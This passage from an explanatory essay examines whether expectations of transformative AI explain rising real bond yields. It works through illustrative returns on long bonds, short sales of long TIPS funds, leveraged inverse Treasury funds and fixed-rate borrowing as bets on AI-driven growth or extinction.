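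If investors did expect a transformation, its effect on yields could be much larger. Suppose the whole rise of 1.4 percentage points since November 2022 reflected the chance of explosive growth or extinction. By the earlier formula for the smallest probability that could explain such a rise, investors would have to see at least a 34% chance of one or the other within thirty years. This explanation fits poorly with the timing of the rise, which happened largely in 2023, when the Fed was still raising rates, and then almost stopped for two years while AI improved rapidly.

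The rise in yields may reflect investors' optimism about more ordinary growth. *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein, 2026) argues that traders are becoming confident that decades of slow growth are over. US incomes and spending are rising by about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation, and a 5% Treasury yield still looks low by comparison. Much of that 7% is inflation, however, and growth at 1990s rates would still be far below the 30% a year that transformative AI might bring.

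The two explanations also have different implications for real yields if firms stopped building. Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights, quoted by Robertson, expects real yields to keep rising until they choke off the borrowing that has been driving them. Pressure from investment should then ease. If yields have instead risen because households and bond investors expect to be many times richer, those people would still want to save less, and real yields would stay high after building stopped. The fall in AI shares in November couldn't show which explanation was right, because the firms hadn't yet cut their spending.

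## What the mechanisms imply for the returns of different bonds

AI could push real yields up or down from their present level, and either move would change the prices of long bonds more than those of short bonds. The financial commentator Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, put the 30-year real yield at 3.02% on 20 August and called a 3% yield on such bonds a "generational rarity". An investor who buys at about that yield can calculate her return under each path for rates.

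### Five years from a 3% yield

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. An investor buys real zero-coupon bonds at a yield of 3% and, after five years, sells any that haven't matured. Real rates at all maturities stay at 3%, jump to 6% just after she buys, or fall to 1%. She could instead hold bills, which mature within months, and keep replacing them. The lower rows give the expected return for four sets of probabilities of a jump and a fall, with the remaining probability assigned to rates staying at 3%. All figures are real returns in percent a year.

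| | Bills | 5-year zero | 10-year zero | 30-year zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates stay at 3% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rates jump to 6% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −10.8 |
| Rates fall to 1% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| Expected: 20% chance of a jump, 20% of a fall | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Expected: 10% jump, 30% fall | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| Expected: 30% jump, 10% fall | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
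| Expected: 50% jump, 10% fall | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 | −1.3 |

Over the five years, the 30-year bond loses 43% in total if rates jump and gains 89% if they fall. The expected returns come from averaging these final sums and converting the average to an annual rate. Averaging the annual rates directly would give 2.4% for the 30-year bond in the fourth row, instead of the correct 3.5%.

The 30-year bond has a lower expected return than the five-year one only if a jump to 6% is more than about 1.24 times as likely as a fall to 1%. Beyond that point, each ten-percentage-point increase in the probability of the jump lowers the 30-year bond's expected return by a little over one percentage point a year.

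AI could make the yield jump to 6% through expected growth or extinction risk alone only if investors' beliefs changed a lot. The jump would roughly halve the price of a bond with 25 years left, so investors who had ignored AI would have to come to believe there was at least a 51% chance of a drastic outcome before the bond matured. If they put the chance at only 20%, the yield would rise to 3.9% at most, and at that yield the bond would return −1.5% a year over the five years.

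Some published models imply smaller moves. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe rate rises by half a percentage point when growth is about 7% a year. If long yields rose by that much, the 30-year bond would return 0.5% a year. Maresca's 2026 model implies a muted effect on yields, closer to a fall of half a point than to a drop to 1%. If yields fell by half a point, the bond would return 5.5%.

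Bonds can lose a lot without AI. As real yields rose after 2021, a PIMCO fund of long TIPS (LTPZ) lost 49% of its purchasing power between 9 November 2021 and 13 November 2026, even with dividends reinvested, according to the website Total Real Returns. That is about −12.6% a year for five years, slightly worse than the worst result in the table.

Bills earn 6% in the table only because short-term rates rise at once. If investors came to expect a boom in the 2030s, long yields could jump years before short rates did, and bills would keep earning 3% in the meantime. The five-year bond would still earn 3%, and the 30-year bond would lose as much as it does in the table. Nominal Treasuries might lose less than real bonds in a boom if, as Kung and colleagues argue, growth also lowered expected inflation and improved the government's finances.

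### Which futures a bond pays in

Two bonds with the same expected return can be worth different amounts to an investor because a dollar matters more to her in some futures than in others. In a boom that everyone shares, long-term bonds lose value, but their owner is richer, so the loss matters less to her. If she loses her wages to AI while other worried savers push interest rates down, her long-term bonds gain value when she most needs the money.

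Suppose a worker sees a 30% chance of a shared boom, in which rates jump to 6% and her consumption rises by half. She also sees a 10% chance that she loses much of her income to AI, rates fall to 1% and her consumption falls by a quarter. With σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth two thirds as much to her in the boom as in ordinary times, and four thirds as much if AI cuts her income. The expected payoff from the 30-year bond is 9% below that of the five-year bond. When each payoff is weighted by how much she would value the money in that outcome, the 30-year bond is 2% below.

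If σ is 0.5, she dislikes a fall in consumption more strongly, so the 30-year bond is worth 5% more to her than the five-year bond despite its lower expected return. But if σ is 1, the 30-year bond is worth 7% less than the five-year bond to an owner of AI companies whose consumption rises by half in both of the unusual futures, because the 30-year bond gains when AI displaces workers, and she doesn't need the money then.

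These figures depend on rates falling when AI displaces workers. If AI displaced workers while an investment boom kept rates at 6%, long bonds would lose money at the same time as their owners lost their wages. Someone who wants protection from displacement but doesn't know whether rates will rise or fall gets more certainty from a real bond that matures when she expects to need the money.

AI shares could protect households better than any bond if households can invest in the companies that profit. In Chen's main example, the singularity that makes households poorer also multiplies the dividends of listed AI companies by 3.2, while a real bond held to maturity pays only what was promised. If displacement is severe enough, no finite price would persuade people in the model to sell this protection. But much of the gain may go to private firms, and a bond still pays if the listed ones fail.

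Some bondholders want to match payments they owe in the future and don't care about booms or wages. Kotok reports that the US Treasury tried to buy back as much as $6 billion of debt on 24 September 2026 and received too few offers. He speculates that the holders were using their bonds to match payments due far in the future. For example, a pension fund that owes a fixed amount of purchasing power in 2056 can buy an inflation-linked zero-coupon bond that pays out that year. A fall in the bond's price before then doesn't affect whether the fund can pay, so the fund may reasonably hold the bond even if the bond's expected return over the next five years is poor.

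### Selling long bonds short

In a 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues proposed betting on higher real rates. The mildest way to do this is to hold fewer long bonds. A bolder way is to sell them short, which means borrowing a bond, selling it, and later buying one back to return to the lender. The short seller keeps the difference if the price has fallen. Chow and colleagues proposed shorting shares of LTPZ, and mentioned that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds.

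While she waits, the short seller owes the lender everything the fund earns, which would be about 6.7% a year with a real yield of about 3% and inflation of 3.7%. If the cash from the sale earns 3.9%, waiting costs her about 2.8% a year before fees. PIMCO lists a duration of 18.9 for the fund, so its real yield would have to rise by about 0.15 percentage points a year for her to break even.

Lenders also charge a fee for borrowing shares, which one reader of the essay found was between 4% and 6.4% a year for LTPZ at his broker. If the fee were the same today, yields would have to rise by between 0.36 and 0.49 percentage points a year for a short position to break even. The fund, with assets of about $700 million, is also too small for a very large bet.

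A fee of this size can wipe out the profit from a correct forecast. Suppose a trader believes there is a 30% chance of a jump to 6% and a 10% chance of a fall to 1%. If she sells the table's 30-year zero short and keeps the proceeds in bills, her expected profit over five years is 15 cents per dollar, but a 4% annual fee would cost her about 20 cents. If she believes the chance of a jump is 50%, her expected profit is 30 cents before the fee and about 10 cents after it.

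The same reader later looked for a cheaper bet in futures on short-term dollar interest rates, which sellers profit from when rates rise. The maturities best suited to a bet on AI in the 2030s were hardly traded. He spent nearly two months trying to sell a December 2032 contract, repeatedly lowering his price, but found almost no interest from buyers. He eventually sold September 2029 contracts, which had more buyers but covered a much shorter period.

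Investors can also buy funds that short nominal Treasuries for them. The essay named TBF, TBT and TTT, whose short positions are one, two and three times the money invested. Chow and colleagues estimated that TTT would return 162% if rates rose by three percentage points, multiplying the three points by a duration of 18 and by the threefold leverage.

This multiplication ignores how steadily rates rise, which also affects the return on such leverage. A fund like TTT resets its bet daily to aim for minus three times each day's return. If bonds rise 2% on Monday and return to their old price on Tuesday, the fund falls from 100 to 94 and then recovers only to 99.5. In a market with a yearly volatility of 15% that ended the year where it began, such losses would add up to about 13% before interest and fees. If bond prices fell steadily instead, the fund could earn more than 162%.

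### What the short sale has earned since January 2023

The 30-year real yield rose from an average of 1.42% in January 2023 to 2.48% in October, according to FRED. A bond with a duration of 20 would have lost about 19% of its price, so a short seller would have gained that much. A reader who returned to the essay when rates were at a 16-year high noted that TTT was up more than 60%. By December the real yield had fallen back to 1.95%, which would have reduced the short seller's gain on price to 10%.

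Real yields later rose to about 3%, but this helped the short seller less than one might expect. LTPZ gained about 6% with dividends reinvested from 19 October 2023 to 19 November 2026, according to Total Real Returns. Real yields rose over this period, which lowered the fund's price, but three years of interest and inflation adjustments more than made up for the fall.

Over both periods, from January 2023 to November 2026, the fund lost roughly 10%, allowing about four points for interest and inflation adjustments in 2023. A short seller would have made about $28 for every $100 of shares she sold if her broker paid her 4.5% a year on the cash. A borrowing fee of 4% to 6.4% a year would have taken $15 to $25 of this, leaving her with $3 to $13. Without interest on the cash, she would have lost money. She was right that real yields would rise, but they rose by about half as much as the three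 points in the essay's calculation, and AI was probably not the main reason.

Someone who bet against long bonds late could lose money quickly. The nominal 30-year yield fell from 5.664% on 5 October 2026 to 5.295% by 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). A fall of that size raises the price of a long bond by about 6%, so a fund that shorts long bonds with threefold leverage would have lost nearly three times as much in seven weeks.

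For people who live on their wages, short selling bonds also adds to the risks that holding bonds would hedge. It makes money in a shared boom, when they need it least, and loses money if rates fall because AI has displaced them. For the worker with a 30% chance of a boom and a 10% chance of losing her income, shorting the 30-year bond and holding the five-year one has an expected gain of 9%, but is worth only 2% to her before costs. If σ is 0.5, she would be better off without the bet even if it cost nothing.

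According to one participant in the debate about the essay, several investors who expect transformative AI soon have bet on AI shares rather than against bonds because they expect higher returns. If AI disappoints, these shares lose value, while a short sale of bonds can still profit from inflation or government deficits. But if AI displaces workers and makes its owners rich, the shares gain and the short sale is likely to lose.

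### Borrowing at a fixed rate

The essay also proposed borrowing while long-term rates were low and spending the money now. A person with a fixed-rate loan is in much the same position as a short seller of bonds. If growth and interest rates rise, she repays a cheap loan out of a much larger income. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists could borrow this way to fund AI safety research, and called it "impatient philanthropy".

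For most people, a mortgage is the only way to borrow for thirty years. A mortgage is a weaker bet on rising rates than shorting a 30-year zero-coupon bond, because the borrower repays part of the loan every year. If mortgage rates rise from 6% to 9% just after someone takes out a 30-year mortgage, the value of the debt falls by about 25%. If the yield on a 30-year real zero-coupon bond rises by the same three points, from 3% to 6%, its price falls by 58%.

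At least in the United States, a mortgage has a large advantage over shorting bonds because most borrowers can repay early. If rates fall, a borrower can refinance at the lower rate, while a short seller has to bear the loss. In return, the borrower pays a higher rate than the government does. If she borrows at 6.5% and keeps the money in Treasury bills earning 3.9%, she loses 2.6% a year while she waits for rates to rise. She also has to make the monthly payments whether or not AI has raised her income.

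Anyone who could borrow long-term on the government's terms in January 2023 would have done well. If they had taken out a 30-year real loan at 1.42%, with a single repayment at the end, the debt's market value would have fallen to about 70 cents per dollar borrowed by August 2026, when the market rate was 3.02%. No household could get such a loan. The gain would help a borrower who could buy back her debt at the market price, or who would otherwise have had to borrow at the new rate, but someone who had already spent the money would still owe the full amount.

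### Why neither trade pays after extinction

The short sale fails if humanity dies out before other investors become frightened. Chow and colleagues call this "foom risk", after "foom", AI researchers' word for a sudden, extreme rise in an AI system's abilities.

A borrower can benefit from borrowing even if other investors never come to share her view. In the essay's example, a woman who thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction next year, and expects the same income otherwise, should want to borrow at any real rate below 100%, because she repays only if humanity survives.

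But she gains only from what she does with the money beforehand, because she won't be alive to benefit from the cancelled debt. Spending it on safety research could lower the risk, but if the research succeeds, she will survive and have to repay the loan. The worst outcome for a philanthropist who has borrowed heavily may be one in which AI neither destroys humanity nor makes her donors richer, because she then has to repay the debt out of an ordinary income.
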